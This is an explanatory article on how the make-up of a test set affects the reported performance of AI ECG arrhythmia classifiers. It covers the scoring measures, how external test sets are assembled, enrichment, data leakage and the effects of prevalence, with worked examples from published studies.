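# Validating an AI arrhythmia classifier on external hospital data: how the make-up of the test set affects reported performance

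## ECG classifiers, test sets and the measures used to score them

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, measured as small changes in voltage by electrodes on the skin. An AI arrhythmia classifier is a program that takes an ECG and outputs the heart rhythm or electrical conduction fault it most likely shows. Developers publish accuracy figures for these programs, and hospitals consult them when deciding what to buy. Each figure comes from running the program on a collection of recordings, called the test set, and depends on both the program and the recordings in that set.

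### Recordings and rhythms

The standard hospital ECG lasts ten seconds and uses ten electrodes on the limbs and chest to produce twelve "leads", each showing the same heartbeats from a different angle. An ambulatory recording, which usually has fewer leads, runs for hours or days while the patient goes about ordinary life wearing a Holter monitor (a portable recorder) or an adhesive patch. Long recordings catch rhythm disturbances that come and go, but they also contain more noise and a much less balanced mix of rhythms, as *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) points out.

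Sinus rhythm is the heart's normal rhythm. Each beat starts in the sinoatrial node, a patch of tissue in the right atrium (one of the two upper chambers). The impulse then travels through the atrioventricular node to the ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping. On the ECG trace, a small bump called the P wave marks the electrical activation of the atria, and a tall spike called the QRS complex marks that of the ventricles.

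In atrial fibrillation, the electrical activity of the atria is disorganised, so the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals. In atrial flutter, a single wave circles the atria about 300 times a minute, which often produces a regular sawtooth pattern on the ECG. An ectopic beat starts early, somewhere other than the sinoatrial node, and also occurs in healthy people. Conduction block delays or stops the impulse between the atria and the ventricles or in one of the branches that supply the ventricles.

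The length of the recording affects what a diagnosis means. The protocol of a screening trial, *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, counts atrial fibrillation only when it lasts at least 30 seconds without a break, so no ten-second ECG can meet its definition. A patient with intermittent fibrillation may also have a normal ten-second ECG. Some programs estimate from such an ECG whether the patient has fibrillation at other times. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* treats this as a separate task from naming the rhythm on the recording, with labels of different reliability. That seems right, because a cardiologist can check the rhythm on the recording itself but needs the patient's other records to check the prediction.

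### From a score to a diagnosis

A classifier normally outputs a score for each diagnosis on its list, usually between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns each score into a yes or a no. The scores need not add up to 1, because one recording can have several diagnoses. For example, a patient in atrial fibrillation may also have bundle branch block and a few ectopic beats.

Tassaddiq, Albarakati and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, built a network of this kind with five outputs: normal ECG, heart attack, changes in the part of the trace where the ventricles recover, conduction disturbance, and hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle). Only conduction disturbance belongs with the rhythm disorders, so this is not a rhythm classifier, but it works the same way. It assigns the heart-attack label at a score of 0.62 or more and the conduction label at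 0.79 or more. The team chose each threshold by trying every value from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01 on recordings set aside for the purpose and keeping the one with the highest F1 (defined below).

That way of choosing a threshold is open to dispute. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should depend on the medical consequences of the two possible errors. In their example, a model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The usual threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for every woman with cancer who gets one. Tassaddiq and colleagues acknowledge that their own thresholds were a research choice and had not been clinically validated.

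### The measures, from one table

In an invented test set of 1,000 ten-second ECGs, 100 show atrial fibrillation according to the reference diagnosis, which the testers take as correct. For rhythms, this diagnosis normally comes from cardiologists reading the same trace. The classifier flags 135 of the recordings at its chosen threshold.

| | Atrial fibrillation | Other rhythm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
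| Classifier positive | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Classifier negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

In an example test set, 100 recordings have the diagnosis and 900 do not. The classifier flags 90 of the first group and 45 of the second. Sensitivity is the share of recordings with the diagnosis that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of recordings without the diagnosis that it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its positive results that are correct, here 90 of 135, or 67%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of its negative results that are correct, here 855 of 865, or 98.8%.

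Sensitivity uses only the recordings with the diagnosis, and specificity only those without it. Adding another 900 recordings of other rhythms, no easier or harder than the first 900, should change neither figure. PPV and NPV use both groups, so they depend on prevalence, the share of recordings in the set that truly have the diagnosis (10% here). Van Calster and colleagues consider the predictive values more clinically relevant because a doctor looking at a flagged ECG knows the classifier's result but does not yet know whether it is correct. Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, also uses both groups. It can be very uninformative, because a program that never flagged anything would score 90% on this test set.

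F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, which equals twice the true positives divided by the same number plus all the errors. Here it is 180 / (180 + 45 + 10), or 0.77. The 855 correct negatives are not counted. If the developers raise the threshold so that the classifier flags 79 recordings, 70 of them correctly, sensitivity drops to 70%, specificity rises to 99%, and F1 rises slightly to 0.78. Twenty more patients with atrial fibrillation go unflagged, and there are 36 fewer false alarms. That is an improvement only if a missed case is less than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, which few cardiologists would accept. F1 does not account for how serious each kind of error is. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures against two requirements, that a correct model should get the best expected score and that a measure should either be purely statistical or weigh the consequences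 of errors properly. F1 was the only measure to fail both.

The F1 score is still widely used in the ECG literature. According to *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, a well-known network trained on 91,232 single-lead ambulatory recordings classified heart rhythms into 12 classes with an F1 of 0.837, compared with 0.780 for the average individual cardiologist.

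Two further measures use every threshold instead of one. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen recording with the diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. The invented test set contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.97 would mean that the fibrillation recording has the higher score in 87,300 of them. Prevalence does not affect the AUC, because every pair takes one recording from each group. The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV ("precision") against sensitivity ("recall"), does depend on prevalence. A program that assigned random scores would have an AUC of about 0.5 on any test set, but its area under the precision-recall curve would be about 0.10 on this one and 0.50 on a test set where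 half the recordings showed fibrillation.

Many researchers prefer the precision-recall area for rare diagnoses because they think AUC is too optimistic. Tassaddiq and colleagues report both for a similar reason. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that AUC measures how well the scores separate recordings with and without the diagnosis at any prevalence, and that the precision-recall area is lower because it measures something else. Their argument seems stronger, but the concern behind the preference is sound, since a classifier with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alerts. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though no recording would then reach the threshold.

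A classifier with many outputs has one set of these figures per diagnosis, and papers usually condense them. A macro average is the mean across diagnoses, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one. A micro average pools all the yes-or-no decisions before calculating the measure, so common diagnoses have more influence on the result.

The measures need some adjustment for long recordings, because a two-week trace has no natural number of negatives to put in the table. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* tested a program named DeepRhythmAI on 14,606 recordings averaging 14 days. It reports false positives per 1,000 days of monitoring instead, with a median of 12 for the program and 5 for human technicians. Sensitivity for critical arrhythmias was 98.6% for the program and 80.3% for the technicians. Cardiologist panels judged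 a random sample of the events that the program or the technicians had detected. The sample excluded arrhythmias that both had missed, so both sensitivities are probably somewhat too high.

### Where the test recordings come from

A classifier should not be scored on the recordings used to train it, because the score can be badly wrong. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using a simple model of death after injury rather than an ECG model. Its AUC was 0.815 when they fitted it to all 20,207 patients. When they fitted it to small samples and scored it on those same samples, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

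Internal testing avoids this by holding back part of the data. The data must be split by patient, because two ECGs from one person resemble each other and should not appear in both parts. Even then, the held-back part comes from the same source as the training data, which for ECGs means the same machines, the same kind of patient and the same labelling habits. Collins and colleagues object to calling such a test set "independent".

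Temporal validation tests a model on later recordings from the hospital that supplied its training data, so the results can reflect changes in equipment, patients and care. External validation, in the strict sense, tests a finished model, without retraining, on data from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also counts testing on a later period at the same hospital as external, so readers who see "external" in an abstract have to check which kind of validation it means.

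Tassaddiq and colleagues put their network through strict external validation. They trained it on 17,084 recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection from Germany, and tested it internally on 2,158 others. They then froze the model and its thresholds and ran it once on 15,931 recordings from Ningbo First Hospital in China.

An external test set may not be representative. The Ningbo collection holds 34,905 recordings, and the team excluded those with no diagnosis in its five groups. This was reasonable for the team's purpose, but it removed more than half of the hospital's recordings on the basis of diagnosis. External sources also differ from one another. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* tested its ECG models on a sample of Canadian adults aged 45 to 85, the UK Biobank research cohort, and recordings from hospitals in several cities. There is no reason to expect atrial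 fibrillation to be equally common, or equally easy to detect, in all of them.

The test recordings should represent the intended-use population, meaning the patients, settings and recording devices the classifier is meant for. For one product, that may be adults who come to an emergency department with palpitations and have a 12-lead ECG there, and for another, outpatients whose doctor has sent them home with a patch. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) state in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* that accuracy is not a fixed property of a test and typically varies between settings and patient groups.

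The most direct way to match the intended-use population is a consecutive sample, which includes every eligible patient or recording from a given period, regardless of diagnosis, and so has the same mix of cases as the clinic. However, the sample must be very large to include enough examples of a rare rhythm. If a rhythm appears in one recording out of 500, collecting 100 examples takes about 50,000 recordings, all of which need a reference diagnosis. Developers therefore often use an enriched test set, in which some diagnoses or patient groups are deliberately more common than in the intended-use population.

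*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists a sensitivity of 86.1% for AI on atrial fibrillation and flutter, against an average of 71.2% for cardiologists, at the same specificity of 94.1%. Lin, Liu and colleagues deliberately omit positive and negative predictive values from the list. They warn that such comparisons come from datasets made for contests between people and machines and may not reflect real-world performance.

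The Ningbo test illustrates how much reported performance can change when the same network is tested on different recordings. The network's macro-average AUC fell slightly, from 0.908 on the German test recordings to 0.889 on the Chinese ones, but its macro-average F1 fell from 0.713 to 0.559. The network and its thresholds were identical in both tests. Heart attacks made up about a quarter of the training recordings and under 6% of those from Ningbo, and the hospitals, machines and labelling also differed. If the two F1 values had appeared in separate papers about two different products, most readers would have concluded that the first product was much better. A difference between two published figures may therefore come from the test sets rather than the models.

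## How a test set is assembled from several hospitals

Tassaddiq and colleagues took both of their test sets from collections compiled by others. A developer who wants a set for a particular product usually has to build one from hospital archives, and any step in that process can change the reported figures. The developer picks the hospitals, writes rules for which recordings may enter, searches the archives for candidates, takes a chosen number from each group, removes unusable recordings, decides what to do about patients with several ECGs, and finalizes the set before running the classifier on it.

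### Hospitals and inclusion rules

Herman, Demolder and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of an automated artificial intelligence system for 12-lead ECG interpretation*, drew about half of their test set from outside hospitals. They trained a system to recognise 20 ECG patterns, including several rhythms, on 932,711 recordings from a heart centre in Aalst, Belgium. Of the 4,122 test recordings, 1,946 came from other patients at the same centre and 2,176 from five public collections, with Brazil and China as the largest contributors. The main results combine both groups. The team reports comparable results on the outside recordings alone, which are more relevant to a buyer elsewhere.

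Public collections are free and labelled, but each comes from particular places and times. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes 21,837 ECGs that 51 German-run sites recorded between 1989 and 1996 on one manufacturer's machines. PTB-XL would be a poor choice as the only test set for a classifier meant for emergency departments today. *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, a review of 108 studies up to May 2026, found that studies on benchmark collections commonly reported high performance, while larger clinical cohorts and external validations gave more moderate figures.

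Inclusion rules set limits on age, dates, recording length and type of machine, and they can remove many recordings. Herman and colleagues began with 1,205,370 ECGs from Aalst and dropped 270,713 (22%) because the patient was under 18, the raw file had gaps or the interval measurements were invalid. Rules that look purely technical can also change the mix of rhythms. For example, a rule requiring a valid PR interval, the time from the start of the P wave to the QRS complex, would exclude every recording in atrial fibrillation, which has no P wave.

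### Searching old diagnoses

Rereading a million ECGs to find a few hundred with a rare rhythm is impractical, so teams search the diagnoses already on file. Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) did this in *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms* to test the 12-class network whose F1 of 0.837 appeared above. They started from reports on adults who wore a single-lead chest patch between 2013 and 2017, in which a technician had reviewed an older program's first reading of each trace. For each rhythm, they randomly sampled patients whose report listed it and took a 30-second strip that contained it, which gave 328 strips from 328 patients. They then deleted the old annotations, and committees of three cardiologists relabelled every strip.

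Relabelling corrects errors in the old reports of the selected ECGs, but it cannot add ECGs that the search missed because the original readers overlooked the rhythm. Suppose 120 ECGs in an archive show a certain rhythm, and the original readers recognised it in 100. A search of their reports finds only those 100. If the classifier detects the rhythm in 95 of them, but in only 12 of the 20 that the readers missed, its reported sensitivity is 95% and its true sensitivity is 89% (107 out of 120).

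Adding a random sample of the unlabelled recordings hardly helps, because on average only one in 3,000 would be a missed case. Searching several sources that make different errors, such as the ECG machine's statement, the cardiologist's report and the pacemaker clinic's records, should find more missed cases. Searching with the classifier under test is the worst option, because the cases it misses could not enter the set and its measured sensitivity would be at or near 100%.

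### Quotas and the arithmetic behind enrichment

If a rhythm appears in one in 500 ECGs, 50,000 consecutive ECGs will contain 100 cases on average, but about half the time they will contain fewer. A team that wants a 95% chance of getting at least 100 cases needs roughly 59,000 ECGs. If two cardiologists each spend one minute on every ECG, reading 50,000 takes about 1,700 hours in total, compared with 33 hours for an enriched set of 100 cases and 900 other recordings.

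Even 100 cases of an arrhythmia give only a moderately precise estimate of sensitivity. The usual approximation for the 95% margin around a sensitivity *p* measured on *n* cases is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is ±4.3 percentage points when *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 100. Narrowing the margin to ±2 points would take about 456 cases, or 228,000 consecutive ECGs if 0.2% of them show the arrhythmia. Herman and colleagues set a minimum of 50 positive and 50 negative recordings for each pattern, guided by the size of earlier test sets. With 50 cases, the margin is ±6 points. They exceeded the minimum for most patterns. For example, 159 of the 1,161 recordings on which they scored rhythm (14%) showed atrial flutter, compared with 73 of 21,837 (0.3%) in PTB-XL.

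The practice of choosing recordings for their rare rhythms long predates neural network classifiers. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which dates from 1980, consists of 48 half-hour ambulatory recordings from 47 patients. Its makers drew some of the recordings at random from a larger pool and chose the rest because they contained uncommon but clinically important rhythms. This was a sensible way to test beat detectors when digital recordings were scarce, and developers of older programs often used the database for training as well. Because of this selection, the proportions of rhythms in the database don't show how often a clinic would see them.

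Hannun and colleagues similarly warn that, because they deliberately over-represented rare rhythms, F1 and other measures that depend on prevalence should not be expected to carry over to the broader population. The quotas also affect their averages, because the team weighted each rhythm's F1 by its frequency in the test set, which the quotas largely determined. The unweighted mean of the 12 F1 scores is 0.785 for the network and 0.726 for the average cardiologist, compared with the published 0.837 and 0.780. The network's lead is almost the same either way, so the comparison depends less on the weighting than the absolute scores do.

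Quotas for age and sex quickly multiply the number of groups. Ten rhythms, four age bands and two sexes make 80 groups. With 100 cases per rhythm, each group has 12 or 13 cases, and the margin of error around a sensitivity of 95% is about 12 points, even using a formula that understates the margin for samples this small. Some groups, such as young women with complete heart block, may stay almost empty however many hospitals take part. Teams therefore tend to set quotas only for each rhythm as a whole and check that the ages and sexes look reasonable. Hannun and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was too small for much analysis by age or sex.

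Filling quotas from several hospitals carries a further risk if one hospital supplies most of a given rhythm, because a model may learn to recognise that hospital's recordings instead of the rhythm. *ECG Analysis to Predict Cardiovascular Diseases*, an opinion article from the European Society of Cardiology, describes a possible case. The model was not a rhythm classifier but sorted ECG printouts into heart attack, previous heart attack, abnormal heartbeat and normal, with a reported accuracy of 99.29%. The recordings came from different datasets, some with a filter cutting off at 100 Hz and others at 25 Hz, so the model may have separated some groups by filter setting. A model trained on such a pool can score higher for the same reason on a test set with the same fault. To avoid this, teams should take recordings with and without each rhythm from every hospital. They should also record what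 fraction of the available recordings they took from each group, because anyone who later weights the results back to the real mix will need it.

### Stratified splits and stratified samples

Stratification can mean either keeping a hospital's mix of heart rhythms in the test set or replacing it with a mix the team chooses. If a hospital has 20,000 ECGs, of which 400 (2%) show atrial fibrillation, a stratified split that sets aside a tenth for testing gives 2,000 ECGs with 40 cases, still 2%. A stratified sample might instead take 200 ECGs with atrial fibrillation and 200 from each of four other rhythm groups, so atrial fibrillation would make up 20% of the test set.

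PTB-XL is the standard example of a stratified split. Wagner and colleagues divided it into ten folds, balanced on all the ECG labels, sex, and age in 20-year bands. The procedure starts with the rarest label and assigns the patients who have it one at a time, putting all of each patient's ECGs into the fold with the largest shortfall of that label. It breaks ties in favour of equal fold sizes. It then moves on to the next rarest label among the remaining recordings. Wagner and colleagues wanted the test fold to resemble the training folds as closely as possible, so that a model's score would not also reflect a shift between them.

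The ninth and tenth folds, intended for tuning and final testing, contain only patients whose ECG labels a human had certainly checked. This selection improves the reference diagnoses, and Wagner and colleagues found that the mix of labels still matched the whole collection very well. It may have given the test fold a slightly larger share of early recordings, since automatic reports became more common towards the end of the recording period.

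Even with a good split, an arrhythmia that is rare in the source will have few cases in the test set. PTB-XL contains 1,514 recordings with atrial fibrillation, which gives the test fold about 150. It has only 14 with second-degree atrioventricular block (some beats fail to reach the ventricles) and 16 with third-degree block (none do), so the test fold gets one or two of each. With two cases, one error lowers the measured sensitivity from 100% to 50%. This is a strong argument for enrichment, and it is also why many papers on PTB-XL group the blocks with other conduction disorders.

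Wagner and colleagues call their procedure "stratified sampling", and the same phrase describes *CODE-15%*, a public subset of a large Brazilian collection. A subset described this way may or may not keep its source's proportions, so readers have to compare the share of each diagnosis before and after sampling. Sangha, Mortazavi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals*, tested one model on both kinds of subset. The model detects six rhythm and conduction disorders from pictures of ECGs. They split 2,228,236 Brazilian recordings 90/5/5 into training, tuning and test parts while keeping the proportions of each disorder and sex, so atrial fibrillation stayed at about 1.8%. They also tested the model on 64 printed ECGs from a rural hospital in Missouri, with 8 to 10 for each disorder, or roughly 14% each.

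### Poor recordings and repeat patients

Some recordings are useless, for example because an electrode came loose. Sangha and colleagues discarded 94,277 ECGs, 4.1% of the original collection, because a program could not find any heartbeats in them. They inspected 50 of these and saw only noise, so the exclusion seems fair. Hannun and colleagues instead made "noise" one of the 12 classes and scored the network on recognising it, which is more informative for a device that will receive noisy recordings in use.

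Cleaning also removes a larger share of recordings from some hospitals than from others. ECGBench, a catalogue of public ECG datasets with software for loading them, applies the same checks to all eight sources of the collection released for the 2021 PhysioNet Challenge. The checks, which flag leads that are zero throughout and implausibly large voltages, exclude 0.2% of the PTB-XL recordings, 6.3% of those from Ningbo and 37.8% of a small Russian set of long recordings. Cleaning a pooled test set this way therefore changes its planned balance of hospitals.

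Herman and colleagues removed every ECG on which their two cardiologists disagreed, to ensure that the recordings were good enough to interpret. But cardiologists also disagree about clean recordings of difficult rhythms. In Hannun's test set, individual cardiologists agreed in only 72.8% of comparisons, and committees settled the disagreements by discussion. Removing such ECGs makes the reference diagnosis more certain but also makes the test easier.

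Several ECGs from one patient carry less information than the same number from different patients, because the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. Hannun and colleagues took one strip per patient, but Herman's 4,122 recordings came from 3,593 patients. If the correlation between a patient's two results is 0.6, 100 ECGs from 50 patients, two from each, give about as much information as 62 from separate patients, and the 4.3-point margin above widens to 5.4 points.

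Using one recording per patient avoids counting the same patient more than once, but the team must say how it chose the recording. Choosing the ECG that shows the arrhythmia is a form of enrichment, since a patient with occasional atrial fibrillation may have nine normal ECGs and one abnormal one. Keeping every recording is often closer to real use, where sicker patients have more ECGs, and the margins of error are still correct if the team calculates them by resampling whole patients.

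### Fixing the set before the test

The last step is to lock the list of recordings, their reference diagnoses and the classifier's thresholds before anyone sees a result. Not all of this was locked in advance for a widely used Brazilian test set of 827 ECGs. Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, built the set to test a network they had trained on CODE, a collection of more than two million ECGs from a telehealth service in the state of Minas Gerais. The training recordings dated from 2010 to 2016 and the test recordings, one per patient, from April to September 2018. Two cardiologists labelled each test recording, and a third decided where they disagreed. Because the same service supplied the training and test recordings, this is temporal validation for Ribeiro's network, though the set can serve as an external test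 set for other people's networks.

| Diagnosis | Share of 2,322,513 development recordings | Share of 827 test recordings | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree atrioventricular block (slowed conduction) | 1.5% | 3.4% | 28 |
| Right bundle branch block | 2.7% | 4.1% | 34 |
| Left bundle branch block | 1.7% | 3.6% | 30 |
| Sinus bradycardia (slow sinus rhythm) | 1.6% | 1.9% | 16 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.8% | 1.6% | 13 |
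| Sinus tachycardia (fast sinus rhythm) | 2.1% | 4.4% | 36 |

The development and test sets match closely in age and sex, with women making up 60.3% of the development recordings and 61.2% of the test set. However, three of the six diagnoses are about twice as common in the test set, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Deliberate selection could explain it, and so could the labelling, since the development labels came from text reports and automatic rules. Either way, the test set is only mildly enriched for these diagnoses.

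The network found 10 of the 13 recordings with atrial fibrillation, a sensitivity of 77%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 92%. The medical students in the same study found 12 of the 13 but raised more false alarms. The 15-point difference in sensitivity is therefore a difference of two ECGs. Ribeiro and colleagues say that their statistical tests do not establish that the network is better than the residents and students, which they attribute to the infrequency of the diagnoses.

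They also set each threshold where F1 was highest on the test set itself. With 13 cases, the best threshold is partly luck and would probably do a little worse on new recordings. Tassaddiq and colleagues avoided this by setting their thresholds on separate recordings. Publishing a test set also makes it less separate from model development, because later teams can check their models against it as often as they like. The organisers of the PhysioNet Challenges kept their final test recordings hidden for this reason.

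### Borrowing ready-made external sets

Many teams now use these public collections as external test sets instead of building their own. For example, *Development of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography to Detect 23 Cardiac Arrhythmias* (2025) divided 22,130 ECGs into development, tuning, validation and competition sets. On the validation set, the AUC was above 0.97 and sensitivity and specificity were above 90% for most arrhythmias. On the competition set, the model ranked first against human readers on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate for each class so that common classes do not dominate. The external test used 32,495 ECGs from the CODE test set, PTB-XL and CPSC2018, a Chinese collection from a 2018 competition, and performance was comparable.

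That is a large external test with data from three countries, but its total size is a poor guide to how well it covers the rarer arrhythmias. PTB-XL supplies about two thirds of the recordings but has only 14 second-degree blocks. The CODE set supplies 827 recordings and has labels for six abnormalities. The evidence that this model works elsewhere is good for common rhythms such as atrial fibrillation, but for the rare ones among the 23 it is limited by the few examples in the borrowed sets.

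The study also followed patients whose ECG the model had wrongly flagged as atrial fibrillation. After adjustment for age and sex, they later developed atrial fibrillation at 1.69 times the rate of patients the model had correctly cleared (95% interval 1.11 to 2.59). Some of these false positives may reflect a real abnormality, but they still count as errors when the task is to name the rhythm on the recording.

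### Leakage

Leakage means that information from the test recordings has reached the model during training. In its simplest form, beats from the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. A half-hour recording in the MIT-BIH database holds about 2,100 beats at 70 beats a minute, so if a developer shuffles all the beats and then splits them, nearly every patient will be in both sets. The model can then learn each person's beat shape instead of the arrhythmia. Splitting by patient prevents this, but the database has only 47 patients, which leaves very few to test on.

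The effect of having the same patients in the training and test sets varies in size. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained their network using a random split of the Brazilian recordings and again using a split by patient, and found no statistically significant difference in performance. Only a split by date made a difference, which they attribute to changes in how the telehealth service worked. The collection had 1.7 million patients with an average of 1.4 ECGs each, so patient overlap could do little to raise the measured performance. Their result does not show that a random split is safe for a small dataset.

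Duplicate recordings can end up on both sides of a split even when the data are split by patient. The change log of *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset 1.0.3* lists recordings that the maintainers removed in favour of another entry, apparently because the two were duplicates. One removed recording was in the ninth fold, and the entry kept in its place was in the third. Since each patient's recordings are all kept in one fold, the two must have been filed under different patient numbers. Few recordings are involved, as PTB-XL has shrunk only from 21,837 to 21,799, according to ECGBench's *PTB-XL* entry.

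Overlap between whole collections distorts results far more. The public training data of the 2021 PhysioNet Challenge holds 88,253 recordings from eight sources, under new record names. ECGBench's maintainers compared the files and found bit-for-bit copies of all 21,837 recordings in the original PTB-XL. The Challenge collection also includes most of the CPSC2018 and Ningbo data that developers use separately. A team that trains on the Challenge data and then reports an "external" result on PTB-XL has tested its model on its own training data. Tassaddiq and colleagues did not have this problem, because they trained on PTB-XL alone and tested on Ningbo, but the same test would not be external for a model trained on the Challenge data. Pooling the Challenge data with PTB-XL into one test set counts thousands of recordings twice.

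Comparing record names will not reveal overlap between the training and test data. Comparing files byte by byte finds exact copies, but it misses cases such as PTB-XL, which comes in versions with 500 and 100 samples per second that contain the same ECGs. It is safer to convert all recordings to the same sampling rate and look for near-identical traces. Overlap between private archives is harder to detect, because a patient treated at two hospitals in one city will have different ECGs in each, under different pseudonyms. Unless the hospitals can match patients by name or national health number before removing those details, the developers' best protection is to choose test hospitals far from the ones that supplied the training data.

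## How the share of each diagnosis changes the reported figures

Some reported figures depend on how common each diagnosis is in the test set, even if the set has no leakage and its reference diagnoses are perfect. Sensitivity and specificity are enough to calculate the exact effect on the predictive values, accuracy and F1, but the precision-recall area requires more information. The AUC does not change, provided that the kinds of recordings with and without the diagnosis stay the same.

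### Predictive values from Bayes' rule

Let Se be the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and π the prevalence. A share π of the recordings have the diagnosis and the classifier flags a fraction Se of them, so its correct alarms make up Se × π of the whole set. The remaining 1 − π of the recordings produce false alarms at a rate of 1 − Sp. PPV is the correct alarms divided by all alarms:

PPV = Se × π / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π))

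The same reasoning applied to the recordings that the classifier clears gives

NPV = Sp × (1 − π) / (Sp × (1 − π) + (1 − Se) × π)

Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that a recording flagged with a diagnosis actually has it. The rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A positive result multiplies the odds of the diagnosis by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), the positive likelihood ratio. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 95% in a test set where half the recordings show atrial fibrillation and in a clinic where 2% do. The ratio is then 19 in both settings. In the test set, the odds rise from 1 to 19, a PPV of 95%. In the clinic, they rise from 1/49 to 19/49, a PPV of 28%.

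| Per 1,000 recordings | 50% with atrial fibrillation | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, flagged | 475 | 95 | 19 |
| Atrial fibrillation, missed | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Other rhythm, flagged | 25 | 45 | 49 |
| Other rhythm, cleared | 475 | 855 | 931 |
| PPV | 95% | 68% | 28% |
| NPV | 95% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
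| Precision-recall area | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The two areas depend on the classifier's scores at every threshold, so their values in the table are based on the assumption that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for recordings with atrial fibrillation and one for the rest. Real scores don't fit such curves exactly, but the changes would be in the same direction.

At 2% prevalence, 49 of the 68 alarms are false, although the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the balanced set. Catching all 20 cases would raise PPV only from 28% to 29%, whereas raising specificity from 95% to 99% would bring it to 66%. NPV rises as prevalence falls, so an enriched set understates it.

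When a diagnosis is rare, false alarms come from the large group of recordings without it, so a small uncertainty about specificity becomes a large one about PPV. A balanced set of 1,000 recordings has only 500 without atrial fibrillation, which gives a specificity of 95% a 95% margin of about 1.9 percentage points. At 2% prevalence, the PPV could then be anywhere from 22% to 39%. Teams that enrich a set to measure sensitivity more precisely should therefore also keep plenty of recordings without the diagnosis.

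The formula can also be used to estimate the share of a diagnosis in a test set from the reported figures. *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms* reports that a commercial program had a sensitivity of 84.2%, a specificity of 97.6% and a PPV of 78.0% on 8,528 short recordings. These figures imply that about 9% of the recordings showed atrial fibrillation. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the program's PPV would be about 42% in a population where 2% do. PPV also varies between groups in practice. Lin and colleagues list PPVs for AI that detects weak heart function, a different task from naming a rhythm, of 4.9–6.9% in outpatients and 32.0–83.3% in groups where the condition was more common.

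### Accuracy, F1 and the two areas

Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence (π): Se × π + Sp × (1 − π). It stays at 95% in the table only because sensitivity and specificity are equal there. For the single-lead program, accuracy would rise from 96.4% to 97.3% as prevalence fell from 9% to 2%, while PPV would fall by almost half.

F1 falls as prevalence falls, though less steeply than PPV at first, because it combines PPV with sensitivity, which does not change with prevalence. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists the Matthews correlation coefficient and Cohen's kappa, which summarize the same four counts, as dependent on prevalence too. Its example is a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, applied where 50% and then 90% of cases are positive. By Bayes' rule, the test's PPV rises from 82%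 to 98% and its NPV falls from 89% to 47%.

Balanced accuracy, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity, minus one) and the positive likelihood ratio are among the measures that do not change with the share of each diagnosis. They are safer for a buyer comparing products whose test sets were enriched to different degrees, though none gives the number of false alarms to expect.

AUC is also stable if only the ratio of patients with the diagnosis to patients without it changes, and the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Van Amsterdam (2025) proves this in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* and discusses when the condition is reasonable. It is most plausible when the disease produces the features the model uses. For example, atrial fibrillation makes the trace irregular both in an outpatient clinic and on a cardiac ward.

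This holds only if the cases stay alike and the non-cases stay alike. A team that selects textbook examples of atrial fibrillation, or adds hundreds of atrial flutter recordings to the comparison group, changes more than the ratio of cases to non-cases. Predicting future atrial fibrillation from a normal-rhythm ECG is a different task, closer to prognosis. For prognosis, van Amsterdam expects the AUC to vary between settings and calibration (the match between predicted and actual probabilities) to remain stable.

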